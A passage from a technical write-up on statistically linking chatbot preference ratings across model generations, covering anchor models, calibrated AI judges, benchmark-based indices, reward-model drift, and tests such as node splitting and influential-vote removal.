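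Simplified pairs suggests an efficient way to collect these votes. Each model already has a score within its own era, which plays the role of the exam mark. If old model *i* has a score of *s*ᵢ and new model *j* has a score of *s′*ⱼ, then

log-odds that *j* beats *i* = *s′*ⱼ + *c* − *s*ᵢ

The shift *c* is the only unknown, so every vote between an old model and a new one helps to estimate it. No model needs to be compared many times. It is better to use as many different prompts and models as possible, and to use each stored answer only once.

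With 300 near-even votes, the shift has a standard error of about 20 Elo points. Collecting them would take less than 30 hours at the 5 to 6 minutes per decision that OCR's judges took, and most chatbot answers are quicker to read than exam scripts. If the new models are much stronger, judges should mostly compare the best old models with the weakest new ones, because lopsided votes carry little information. The standard error from 300 votes rises to 28 points when the new model in each pair is rated 300 points higher.

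The formula assumes that scores from both eras have the same unit. The analyst can check this by multiplying *s′*ⱼ by a slope and estimating the slope too, provided the pairs include new models that are far apart in strength. The scores within each era also have errors, but these largely average out if the votes involve many models.

### When the prompts differ

Sometimes the new models can't answer the old prompts, perhaps because they too have been retired. That leaves two sets of stored answers, each to a different set of prompts.

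Judges could compare an answer to a 2023 prompt with an answer to a 2026 prompt, much as examiners compare scripts from different exam papers. If the 2026 prompts are harder, the bias in Ofqual's exercises suggests that judges would give the new answers too little credit, so the link would understate progress. Two random chatbot prompts also differ far more than two years' exam papers in the same subject.

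A better solution is to create an anchor after the fact. The anchor can be any model, D, that can run today and answer both sets of prompts. Judges compare D's answers with A's on the 2023 prompts and with B's on the 2026 prompts, so they only compare answers to the same prompt.

The log-odds then add as they do for any other anchor. If D beats A in 70% of votes and B beats D in 65%, B leads A by about 255 Elo points, with a standard error of 26 points if each comparison has 400 votes. The same judges vote on both comparisons at the same time, which removes one source of drift.

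This method assumes that D is equally strong on both sets of prompts. If D has seen the 2023 prompts in training, it will do too well against A, and the link will exaggerate B's lead. Using several bridge models helps reveal such problems.

### Using an AI judge

An AI judge can compare thousands of old and new answers cheaply, but its verdicts may not produce the same distances as human votes. Kargi and Salinas (2026) measured this difference in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* and found a way to reduce it.

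Kargi and Salinas took human votes on 55 models from Arena and had eight AI judges each assess about 25,000 of the same pairs. The judges scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Counting each AI verdict as a win, a loss or a tie gave rankings close to the human ones, but the distances between models were not close. The scores differed from the human scores by 45.9 Elo points on average, and strong models tended to come out too high and weak ones too low. People often disagree about two similar answers, so their votes split fairly evenly. Counting a narrow AI preference as a full win makes the same pair look much less even.

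Their solution is to convert the judge's score difference *s* into a probability:

P(people prefer the first answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−β*s*)

They estimated β for each judge from the human votes, leaving out ties, and then used the resulting win probabilities in place of wins and losses in the Bradley-Terry fit. The estimates ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. If β is 0.5, a 1-point difference on the judge's scale counts as a 62% chance of winning, and a 4-point difference counts as 88%.

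To test this, they held out each model in turn, estimated β without any human votes on it, and then used the AI verdicts to place it among the others. The next table gives the average error in Elo points, including for two other datasets and for models that joined Arena after a cutoff date.

| Test | AI judges | Error with wins and losses | Error with calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Arena dataset | 8 | 45.9 | 17.9 |
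| Newer Arena dataset | 7 | 69.1 | 21.9 |
| French votes from the site compar:IA | 7 | 104.4 | 37.1 |
| Models arriving after the cutoff | 5 | 67.2 | 25.1 |

Most of the gain seems to come from shrinking the scale rather than from knowing how strongly the judge preferred an answer. Treating every AI win as a 75% chance of winning, whatever the margin, gave an average error of 17.5 points. But Kargi and Salinas could choose 75% only with hindsight, whereas they can estimate β from human votes on other models.

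Calibration can't fix a judge whose scores carry little information. On the French data, Qwen3-32B picked a different winner in 46.8% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Calibration reduced its average error from 62 to 50 points, but its rank correlation with the human scores fell from 0.81 to 0.58. It is therefore worth checking both the average error and the rank correlation.

### Can the calibration cross eras?

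Linking separate eras is harder than any of these tests, because in all of them human votes connected the models that determined β. When two eras share no model, the analyst can estimate β from the human votes within each era but has to assume that it also applies to pairs with one model from each era.

If the two eras give different values of β, the size of the link depends on which one is right. Suppose the judge scores new answers 2 points higher than old ones in every pair. The new models then lead by 139 Elo points if β is 0.4 and by 208 if it is 0.6.

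Even if both eras give the same β, the judge may be biased in the same direction on every cross-era pair. It might give higher scores to the style of newer models, or to answers that resemble its own. If this adds 0.3 points to every new answer and β is 0.5, the new models gain 26 Elo points that people would not have given them. Averaging a link over many models partly cancels the errors for individual models, but it does not cancel this bias.

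The test on later arrivals comes closest to linking eras, but its three cutoffs were all in May 2025 and both groups of models came from one site, so it is weak evidence about models three years apart. Kargi and Salinas also found that their error ranges did not transfer well. They had set the ranges on the main dataset to contain a model's human score 90% of the time. Without recalibration, the ranges contained it only 71% of the time on the newer Arena data and 82% on the French data. Reusing β, however, barely increased the average error.

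A small set of human votes on cross-era pairs is the best protection. The overall shift is a single number, and 300 votes can estimate it to within about 20 points without AI verdicts. AI verdicts are more useful for details that would take too many human votes, such as separate shifts for dozens of prompt categories. The human votes can then correct the average.

### Can a prior supply the missing constant?

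If the old answers are gone too, no judge can compare them with anything. The rating system Polyrating appears to offer a purely statistical solution because it removes an arbitrary constant from comparisons between tasks.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, wanted to know how much better or worse a model is on, say, Chinese prompts than in general. Fitting each task separately can't answer this, because each fit has its own zero. They therefore gave each model a base rating plus an adjustment for each task:

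rating on task = base rating + adjustment

A normal prior with a mean of zero pulls the adjustments towards zero. If every model's Chinese adjustment were 40 points higher, the adjustments would predict the votes equally well but would be less probable under the prior, so the constant is no longer arbitrary.

Polyrating's results look more sensible than those of separate fits, the usual approach. The separate fits held Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 on every task. Almost every other model then appeared to gain substantially on Chinese prompts, probably because Mixtral is weak at Chinese. GPT-4o, for example, appeared to gain 52 points. Polyrating instead adjusted GPT-4o by −3 and yi-large-preview, a model built for both Chinese and English, by +37.

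The constant still comes from assuming that models are, on average, equally good at every task. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that if every model did badly on some task, the leaderboard would not show it.

Polyrating also does not by itself connect two eras that share no model. Its prior applies only to the adjustments, so adding 100 points to every old model's base rating would not change the fit. A prior on the base ratings would connect the eras, but only by making the two generations' ratings about equal, as penalties in other rating software do.

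### Benchmark scores as the connection

However, Polyrating can treat benchmark results as votes. For each question, a model that answered correctly counts as beating one that answered wrongly, and two models that were both right or both wrong tie. If old and new models were tested on the same benchmark, these results link the two groups.

In such a fit, the benchmark is another task with its own adjustments. Suppose the new models average 300 points above the old ones on the benchmark, and no human vote connects the two groups. The prior pulls the average adjustment in each group to zero, so the gap in base ratings is also about 300 points. In effect, the method assumes that people's preferences have moved as far as the benchmark scores.

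The size of that gap depends on the benchmark. On an easy one, even weak models answer most questions correctly, so all the models score close together. Dekoninck and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the benchmark's win rates to match human votes as closely as possible, but those votes only compare models within the same era. In one of their tests, using benchmark results reduced the number of human votes needed for a given accuracy by 41%. Human votes already connected the models in that test, so the reduction reflects better precision, not the recovery of a missing constant.

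Old and new models have often taken different benchmarks, because developers stop reporting a benchmark once most models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation, deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index by joining benchmarks through the models that took more than one. Its formula resembles those used for exams:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = *L*(*a*_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b))

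*L* is the logistic curve, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If the 2023 models have scores on benchmark X, the 2026 models have scores on benchmark Y, and some 2024 models have scores on both, a joint fit puts all of them on one scale. The 2024 models don't need to appear in either preference dataset. The method assumes that a single dimension of capability explains the scores and that no model's training data included the benchmark questions.

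### From capability to preference

A capability scale is not enough to link preference scores, because people also care about things that benchmarks don't measure. The analyst has to estimate how capability relates to preference, as Bramley's method does for marks and quality.

Suppose that within each era, a model with 1 more point of capability tends to score 8 Elo points higher with voters. If the new models average 30 more points of capability than the old ones, a regression that predicts Elo from capability will place them 8 × 30 = 240 Elo points higher on average.

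One could just as well fit the line the other way, predicting capability from preference scores. If the correlation between the two within each era is 0.8, this gives a lead of 240 / 0.8² = 375 points. The first line assumes that equally capable models from the two eras are equally popular on average, while the second assumes that equally popular models are equally capable on average. We can't tell from the votes which is true, so it is best to report both figures.

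As the correlation weakens, the first estimate shrinks towards zero and the second grows without limit. The same problem biased the regression of marks on quality scores. At a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate is four times the first, and the link is hardly worth making.

The relationship can also change between eras. If developers have learned to write more appealing answers without improving at benchmarks, new models will be more popular than their capability suggests. If this adds 60 Elo points to their ratings, the first line understates their lead by 60. Benchmark questions in the new models' training data would have the opposite effect.

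Other measurements, such as the computing power used in training or the share of answers with a factual error, could replace benchmark scores. The analyst would have to measure them the same way for both eras and again assume that their relationship with preference had not changed.

### When only an assumption is left

Without stored answers or outside measurements, an analyst can still link the datasets by assuming that two particular models are equally good, such as a model and its immediate replacement. This assumption is risky, as the gap between two successive versions of GPT-4 in Arena's early ratings shows.

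A weaker assumption gives only a lower limit on how much the average model has improved. Suppose a company's 2023 flagship was 150 points above the average model of its era, and its 2026 flagship is 20 points above the average of its own. If the newer flagship is at least as good as the older one, the average model has improved by at least 130 points. Readers can easily judge whether they believe this assumption.

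The table compares the main options, assuming that a single shift is enough.

| Option | Cost | Assumption | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compare new answers with stored ones to the same prompts | About 300 votes for a standard error of 20 to 30 points | The old prompts suit the link's purpose | New models have trained on the prompts |
| People compare a bridge model with stored answers from each era | About four times as many votes for the same precision | The bridge model is equally strong on both sets of prompts | The bridge model suits one set better |
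| People compare answers to different prompts | Similar numbers of votes, but each takes longer | Judges allow fully for difficulty | Judges give too little credit for answers to harder prompts |
| A calibrated AI judge compares old and new answers | Thousands of cheap verdicts, plus human votes within each era | The judge matches people as well across eras as within them | The judge favours one era's style |
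| Benchmark scores or other shared measurements | Very little if the scores already exist | Preference and capability are related in the same way in both eras | New models become more appealing without scoring higher, or the reverse |
| An assumption about particular models | None | The chosen models are equal, or one is at least as good as the other | The votes cannot reveal that the assumption is wrong |

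## Linking individual responses through a reward model

Most of the methods so far give each AI model one score. A reward model instead scores individual responses, including ones that nobody has judged. It is usually a language model with its final layer changed to output one number, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for response *y* to prompt *x*. Training adjusts the network so that putting the difference between two responses' rewards through the logistic curve predicts the recorded choices as well as possible.

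Fang and colleagues treat this as a Bradley-Terry model whose items have no free scores of their own, only scores computed from their features.

Shared features are necessary because the comparisons are so sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that *N* responses often come with only *N*/2 comparisons, since each response appears in just one. The comparison graph is then a set of separate pairs, which would fail the connectivity check for a leaderboard. The network links these pairs by giving similar responses similar rewards. Sun and colleagues proved that if the true reward is smooth enough, the fitted reward differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. But this guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that judges compared, so it doesn't cover reward differences between old and new responses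 if nobody compared the two.

### Training on several generations at once

Developers have pooled comparisons from successive models for years. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a chat model, collected comparisons of its answers, added them to the existing data, and retrained both the reward model and the chat model. In a controlled test, they trained one chat model using about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers and another using the same number split evenly among three stages of development. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second.

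For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and mixed in open datasets about other models. The added data showed no sign of doing harm. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs from two public datasets and in-house data.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of combining preference data over four simulated rounds. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions, judged by a large reward model instead of humans. Pooling every round's data produced better chat models than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Gains shrank after the third round. Part of pooling's advantage probably came from having more data.

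Pooling data across rounds helped even though both responses in each of their pairs came from the same round's model. This is plausible because improving a chat model only requires the reward model to rank that model's own answers to the same prompt. Linking also requires measuring the difference in quality between an old model's answer and a new model's answer.

### Two constants that the pairs leave open

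Each prompt has its own arbitrary zero, so adding any function of the prompt, *h*(*x*), to the rewards changes no prediction.

Average rewards can mislead when the prompts differ. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a chat model for Meta's social apps. When they looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average reward, role-play and romantic conversations were over-represented by a factor of four. Longer conversations got lower rewards whether or not they were harder. Comparing the average reward of 2023 answers to 2023 prompts with that of 2026 answers to 2026 prompts would have the same flaw. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt is safer.

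Even then, a second constant remains. Suppose the reward depends on a response's length ℓ, in hundreds of words, and on an indicator *E* that is 0 for old responses and 1 for new ones:

*r* = *β*ℓ + *δE* + *h*(*x*)

If judges compared old responses only with old ones and new only with new, *E* is the same on both sides of every pair, so *δ* cancels and the predicted log-odds are *β*(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂). Suppose that in both eras an answer 100 words longer than its rival wins 62% of the time, so *β* is 0.5, and that new answers are on average 100 words longer than old ones.

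| Value of *δ* | Predictions for the training pairs | Average new answer's lead over the average old one, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Identical | 0 |
| 0 | Identical | 87 |
| 2 | Identical | 434 |

A penalty on large coefficients would set *δ* to zero and return 87 points. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that length is the only relevant difference between the eras.

A real reward model has no feature labelled "era", but it has many features like length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on superficial features and found that they favoured the structured response 89.5% of the time and the verbose one 60.1%. It traced such biases to the training data. If new answers have more headings and lists, their rewards will rise, whether or not people prefer them to the old ones. A reward model can also miss a real improvement. If every new model can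 solve some kind of problem and no old model could, correctness on those problems never differs within a pair, so the network can't learn from the pairs how much to reward it.

Sun and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicts from a single response whether it won its comparison. It performed better than the Bradley-Terry version when more than about 10% of the labels were wrong. But it is a poor choice for linking, because exactly half of the responses in each era won. A classifier that can tell the eras apart will therefore tend to predict an average win rate of 50% for both, however much better the new responses are.

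The unit of reward can also differ between datasets. *Llama 2* added a margin to the training formula, so that the winner's reward had to exceed the loser's by more when the judge rated the winner "significantly better". With a margin of 1 on every vote, a response that wins 90% of its votes leads by 3.1 logits, compared with 2.2 without the margin. If only the new era has such ratings, its reward gaps will be too wide.

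### When new responses fall outside the old range

In the example, length had the same effect everywhere. Suppose instead that old answers run from 100 to 300 words and each extra 100 words adds 0.5 logits, while new answers run from 800 to 1,000 words and each extra 100 words subtracts 0.2 logits.

A reward model trained only on the old pairs might extend the first trend and put a 900-word answer 608 Elo points above a 200-word one. Adding the new pairs corrects the trend among long answers, but no pair shows how scores change between 300 and 800 words, so all three curves below fit the data from both eras equally well.

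| Effect of length between 300 and 800 words | Lead of a 900-word answer over a 200-word one, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Helps up to 400 words, then hurts | 0 |
| Changes gradually from helping to hurting | 182 |
| Helps up to 700 words, then hurts | 365 |

So pooling can leave the level undetermined even without an era indicator. Answers of intermediate length would help if judges compared them with both shorter and longer answers.

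*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that accuracy fell as responses moved away from the training data. The predicted probabilities, however, were most misleading for responses just outside the training data, where the model was overconfident, and were well calibrated for responses far outside it. The next generation of models may well produce answers in the range where overconfidence is worst.

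### Accuracy on newer models' answers

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term *reward-model generalization gap* for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training responses and how well it does so on responses from the model it is used to improve. *Llama 2* warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly without comparisons of the latest model's answers, so Meta collected new comparisons before each round of training.

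Nie and colleagues provide the best recent measurements. They trained four reward models, each on all the data up to a certain batch, and tested all four on every batch. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each reward model picked the same winner as the annotators, who read saved conversations.

| Training data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
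|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Reward model accuracy fell by 11 to 16 percentage points on a batch only a month or so newer than the training data. On live conversations, the September model got 60.8% of its own batch right and between 50.0% and 51.3% of the later ones, which is close to guessing. Adding new data restored accuracy without making the reward models worse on old batches. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant.

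Both the chat model and the users' conversations changed between batches, so the table can't show how much of the loss came from new kinds of answers.

Accuracy can also be lower on newer answers because better answers are harder to tell apart, rather than because the data are stale. Bai and colleagues drew this conclusion when their final reward model scored 74% on pairs from their early models, 70% on a middle group and 67% on the latest, although it had trained on all three. The last row of the Meta table rules out this explanation for most of the loss of accuracy there, because the December pairs were no harder than the others once the reward model had trained on that batch.

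Comparisons of public datasets of different ages give less clear results. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for reward models trained on each of many datasets. Models trained on either of two Arena datasets averaged about 62 over seven benchmarks, while those trained on newer mixtures made for the OLMo 2 models averaged about 69. On the benchmark of human preferences, though, the Arena-trained models did better, scoring 67 and 69 against about 63. The datasets also differ in who judged, what they judged and how many pairs they contain, so age may explain little of the difference in scores.

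Adding more old data does not fix a reward model's errors on new responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the realistic assumption that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training on old responses then finds the best approximation for those responses, but a different one would be best for the new responses. Even unlimited old data would only give a more precise estimate of the first approximation.

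### Nobody has tested the distance between generations

All these accuracies measure how often the reward model scores the winning response higher within a batch. If both responses in every pair come from the same generation, adding 1,000 points to the reward of every new response would not change the accuracy. No study has trained a reward model on separate generations and then checked the reward gap between them against human votes comparing old and new responses to the same prompts.

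Nie and colleagues come closest, because they compared each early version of their chat model with the one before it. People preferred the newer version in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, a lead of 1 to 17 Elo points. Its win rate under their reward models was higher, at 53.6% to 57.6%, or 25 to 53 points. If a reward model overstated each step by 30 points, a chain of five steps would overstate the total lead by 150 points.

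This is a reason for caution about using reward models to measure progress, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing constant. Each new version had been trained to earn high rewards, which by itself would inflate its win rate. Some training pairs may also have contained responses from different versions.

A later version, version 12, shows how large the inflation can be. On prompts from users, the reward model gave it a 70.7% win rate over its predecessor, a lead of 153 points. On internal prompts, the same reward model put it 44 points behind. After release, one of Meta's two measures of user engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now treats reward-model win rates above 65%, or a large gap between results on the two sets of prompts, as a warning sign. An analyst could check a link the same way, by computing the lead separately on several sets of prompts.

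### Which new comparisons would fix the level

The most direct solution is to have people compare old and new responses to the same prompt. *E* then differs within the pair, so we can estimate *δ*. Suppose the reward model predicts that new responses will win 65% of a set of such pairs, but people choose them in 80%. The missing constant, *δ*, is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.77 logits, so the new responses' rewards should rise by about 133 Elo points relative to the old ones.

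It makes sense to estimate this correction separately before retraining on the new pairs. A few hundred pairs are enough to estimate one constant, but they would have little influence on the network if they were mixed with 100,000 others for retraining. If the correction differs between coding and writing prompts, each type of prompt needs its own.

Developers can also build such pairs into routine data collection. For *Llama 2*, the two answers in each pair came from different model variants. Bai and colleagues deployed models from several rounds at once, partly to keep the answers varied, and this also let them compare those models directly. If the previous generation wrote one of the two answers in a small share of new pairs, every later reward model would have a link between generations.

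The winner in each of these pairs has to be chosen by actually comparing the two answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* includes pairs in which a good answer from DeepSeek-V3 beats a deliberately bad one from its stronger successor, DeepSeek-V3-0324. This is a sensible way to stop a reward model from favouring an answer just because it reads like the stronger model's. But using these pairs to link the two versions would give a badly wrong result, because the older version always wins. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) warns that test pairs taken from different models can introduce style biases. Matching old and new answers on length and formatting in some of the pairs helps separate style from quality.

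Comparisons across prompts could determine both constants. Sun and colleagues simulated such comparisons with six language models and two datasets, using 40,000 comparisons per run. Reward models trained on randomly paired answers to different prompts selected better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The gain was largest when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality, because answers to different prompts then differed more and were easier to judge. If two eras contributed equally to the pool, about half of these random pairs would contain one answer from each era.

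However, the labels came from another reward model, which can score any answer to any prompt on a common scale. People may not have such a scale for comparing a poem with a bug fix, and exam judges give too little credit for work on harder questions. Same-prompt pairs are the better choice whenever a new model can answer the old prompts.

Meta's results show that new labels on current answers restore the reward model's accuracy within the new era. These labels don't help estimate *δ* if both answers in each pair are new.

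*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) is another method that adapts a reward model without new labels. It repeatedly adjusts the reward model to the chat model's current answers during training, which made the chat model improve faster. If used for linking, a method that makes the network represent old and new answers similarly could also erase a real difference in quality between them.

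Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old pairs. They weight each pair by the probability that the new model would write both responses, divided by the same probability for the old model. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot experiments, where the new model was a further-trained version of the old. Between separate generations, the weights could become extreme. If the new model is 5% more likely to produce each of a response's 200 tokens, it is about 17,000 times as likely to produce the whole response, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 300 million. The fit would then depend on only a few pairs. The reweighted pairs also still compare old responses only with each other, so they don't show how the old responses compare with the new ones.

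## Testing a link and reporting its error

Every linking method gives an estimate even when its assumptions fail, and that estimate can have a large bias despite a small standard error. The tests below can reveal many such errors. Most reuse existing votes, but one needs direct comparisons between old and new models, which the analyst has to set aside before fitting anything.

### Leave out each anchor in turn

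The quickest test is to leave out each anchor in turn and estimate the shift again. In a joint fit, it is better to split the omitted anchor into two models, one for each era, as for an anchor that has drifted, than to delete its votes, because those votes still help compare the other models within each era.

The table applies this test to the earlier example of four anchors with shifts of 1.30, 1.25, 1.35 and 0.70 logits.

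| Anchor left out | Shift in logits | Change in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | – |
| Anchor 1 | 1.10 | −9 |
| Anchor 2 | 1.12 | −6 |
| Anchor 3 | 1.08 | −12 |
| Anchor 4 | 1.30 | +26 |

If each of *m* anchors gives a shift with standard error σ, removing one anchor typically moves the average by about σ/√(*m*(*m* − 1)) through chance alone. Here that is 0.14/√12 = 0.04 logits, or 7 Elo points, so a change of 26 points is too large to ignore.

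Checking how the final conclusion changes is also useful. *Systematic review and mixed treatment comparison*, a study of dressings for diabetic foot ulcers, removed trials one at a time and recalculated which treatment was probably best. The equivalent for a link is to check whether B still leads A after each removal, and by how much.

Leaving out one anchor at a time can miss a fault that two anchors share. If the four shifts were 1.30, 1.30, 0.70 and 0.70, removing one of the low anchors would change the average by only 17 points, but removing both would change it by 52. Anchors from the same developer should therefore also be left out together. This test can't detect drift that is the same for all the anchors.

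### Compare independent routes between the same models

Medical researchers often need to compare two treatments that no trial has tested against each other. According to *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison*, the earliest and simplest technique comes from a 1997 paper by Bucher and colleagues. It compares the two treatments through a third, such as a placebo, just as A is linked to B through C. The method usually uses odds ratios, whose logarithms add in the same way as log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model.

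When a direct trial also exists, researchers can test whether the two kinds of evidence agree. *Identifying inconsistency in network meta-analysis* gives the test for a loop of three treatments:

ω = direct estimate − indirect estimate

*z* = ω / √(variance of direct estimate + variance of indirect estimate)

The variance of the indirect estimate is the sum of the variances of its two links. If the evidence is consistent, *z* should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. In *Treating Depressive Symptoms in Psychosis*, a loop of yoga, exercise and usual care failed this test with a *z* of 2.47.

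The same formula can compare two indirect routes. Suppose anchors C and D both link old model A to new model B.

| Comparison | Votes | Win rate | Lead in logits | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C, 2023 | 400 | 60% | 0.405 | 0.0104 |
| B against C, 2026 | 400 | 85% | 1.735 | 0.0196 |
| A against D, 2023 | 400 | 55% | 0.201 | 0.0101 |
| B against D, 2026 | 400 | 70% | 0.847 | 0.0119 |

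The route through C puts B 1.329 logits (231 Elo points) ahead of A, and the route through D puts it 0.647 logits (112 points) ahead. The two estimates differ by 119 points, with a standard error of 40 points from adding all four variances. That gives a *z* of 3.0, and a disagreement this large would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

Without this test, the analyst might average the two routes' estimates, weighted by precision, and report a lead of 162 points with a standard error of 20. That result would look more precise than either route's estimate, even though the two clearly disagree.

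The test doesn't show which route is wrong. *A Primer on Network Meta-Analysis for Dental Research* describes a loop of gum treatments with an indirect estimate of 0.99, from 18 trials, and a direct estimate of 0.6, from a single trial. Having more trials does not make an estimate unbiased. For the two AI models, a third anchor or a check of whether C or D has changed would help find the fault.

A larger network contains many loops. *Clinical efficacy of different blood purification modes on severe acute pancreatitis* shows how researchers can test one at several levels. It applied an overall test to the network, a test of each loop, and *node splitting*, which compares the direct evidence on each pair with the evidence from the rest of the network. For preference data, the analyst can split a pair by adding a term ω to the log-odds for its direct votes only:

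log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + ω

If ω is clearly different from zero, the direct votes give a different result from the other routes. With 20 such tests at the 5% level, about one will fail by chance, so a single marginal failure is weak evidence of a real difference.

A pass can also mean little, because the two routes in the example would have to differ by at least 78 points to fail. They also depend on similar assumptions, so a change in taste that hurts C and D equally would not show up. Comparing routes with different weaknesses is more informative. For example, one route could use live anchors and the other could use stored answers that today's judges compare with new ones.

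### Predict direct comparisons that the fit has not used

The best test is to predict the results of direct votes between old and new models, then compare the predictions with the actual results. These votes don't involve the anchors, so they can reveal drift that all the anchors share. They can also reveal a wrong slope or curve. Stored answers can stand in for old models that no longer run.

Suppose the link predicts an even match but is wrong by 30 Elo points. The true win rate is then 54.3% instead of 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of votes needed is about

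*n* = [1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √(0.543 × 0.457)]² / (0.543 − 0.5)² ≈ 1,060

| Error in the predicted lead | Votes needed at even strength |
|---|---|
| 20 Elo points | 2,370 |
| 30 | 1,060 |
| 50 | 380 |
| 100 | 100 |

With 400 votes, the test would detect a 30-point error about 41% of the time. If the predicted lead were 400 points instead of zero, the test would need about three times as many votes for the same chance of detection.

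These figures are for detecting any error in the prediction, including chance error in the votes used to make the link. Showing that the link has a bias beyond its stated error is harder. If the link's standard error is 20 points, even unlimited held-out votes could not reliably detect a 30-point bias, because chance alone could produce an error of that size.

The votes should cover many pairs and prompts, because individual pairs can depart from the chain rule by about 30 points. With only one pair, the analyst could not tell whether such a departure was an error in the link. Thirty pairs with about 35 votes each would average out most of these departures.

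Including some pairs with larger predicted leads also tests the slope. If pairs with a predicted lead of zero are even, but pairs with a predicted lead of 300 points have an actual lead of only 250, the shift is correct near zero but the scale is too wide.

If the link passes, the analyst can add the held-out votes to the final fit. If it fails, the analyst can use them to correct the link, but needs new votes to test the corrected link.

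This test covers only the kinds of prompts in the held-out set and the standards of its judges. If the link is meant to reflect 2023 tastes, a disagreement with 2026 judges may come from a change in taste rather than an error in the link.

### Remove the most influential votes

A link may also depend too heavily on a few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, developed a fast way to check this for leaderboards:

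1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model and choose two models with similar scores.
2. Estimate how much each vote in the dataset affects the difference between those scores.
3. Remove the few votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead.
4. Refit the model and see whether the order has changed.

The refit confirms every reversal the method reports, but the method can miss others because it only estimates which votes matter most. Checking about 50,000 votes on a personal computer took less than three minutes.

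Removing two of the 57,477 human votes (0.003%) in a Chatbot Arena dataset moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The next table shows how many votes or matches were enough to change first place in several datasets.

| Dataset | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
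| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena, human judges | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human judges | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But they found that robustness also depends on how close the scores are. Two nearly tied models can swap places after a tiny change in their scores, as the basketball results also show. The experiment is therefore good evidence against taking a narrow lead for first place seriously, but it doesn't show that Arena's scores are far off.

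In slides about the same work, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. For a link between eras, that means 1% of the votes that connect the eras. The next table shows the effect of removing two of an anchor's wins when the anchor has 400 votes against a new model.

| Anchor's wins in 400 votes | New model's lead | Lead after removing two of those wins | Change |
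|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 301 | 307 | 6 |
| 12 | 604 | 636 | 32 |
| 4 | 798 | 919 | 120 |

Two votes are 0.5% of the votes in this link. If the dataset also has 100,000 votes between models of the same era, the two votes are 0.002% of the total, but in the last row they change the distance between the eras by 120 Elo points.

The method works on the difference between any two scores, so the analyst can apply it directly to A and B. When A and B are linked only through C, their ranking is much more robust to the removal of votes than the distance between their scores. Putting A ahead of B would require removing 118 of the 800 votes, but removing 10 of C's wins over B would add about 30 points to B's lead.

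Analysts should examine influential votes closely but keep them in the data unless there is an independent reason to reject them. Upsets are rare but do happen, and deleting them makes every large gap look larger. A link can also pass this test and still be wrong, because drift affects many votes slightly instead of being concentrated in a few.

### Refit with another curve and another mix of prompts

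Some choices in the analysis have no single right answer, so the fit is worth repeating with reasonable alternatives. Replacing the logistic curve with a normal curve, scaled so that the two agree at a 200-point lead, lowers B's lead through C by only 9 points, from 231 to 222. The difference is much larger for anchors that lose nearly every vote.

The mix of prompts can matter just as much. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, switching from the 2023 mix to the 2026 mix raised B's lead by 136 points. Other useful variations are dropping ties and adding a slope.

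The spread of these results is not a standard error, because the analyst chose the alternatives rather than drawing them at random. It is clearer to report the main estimate with its error and list the alternatives beside it. Even if all the versions agree, they may share a fault, such as an anchor that changed.

### Why resampling votes gives too small an error

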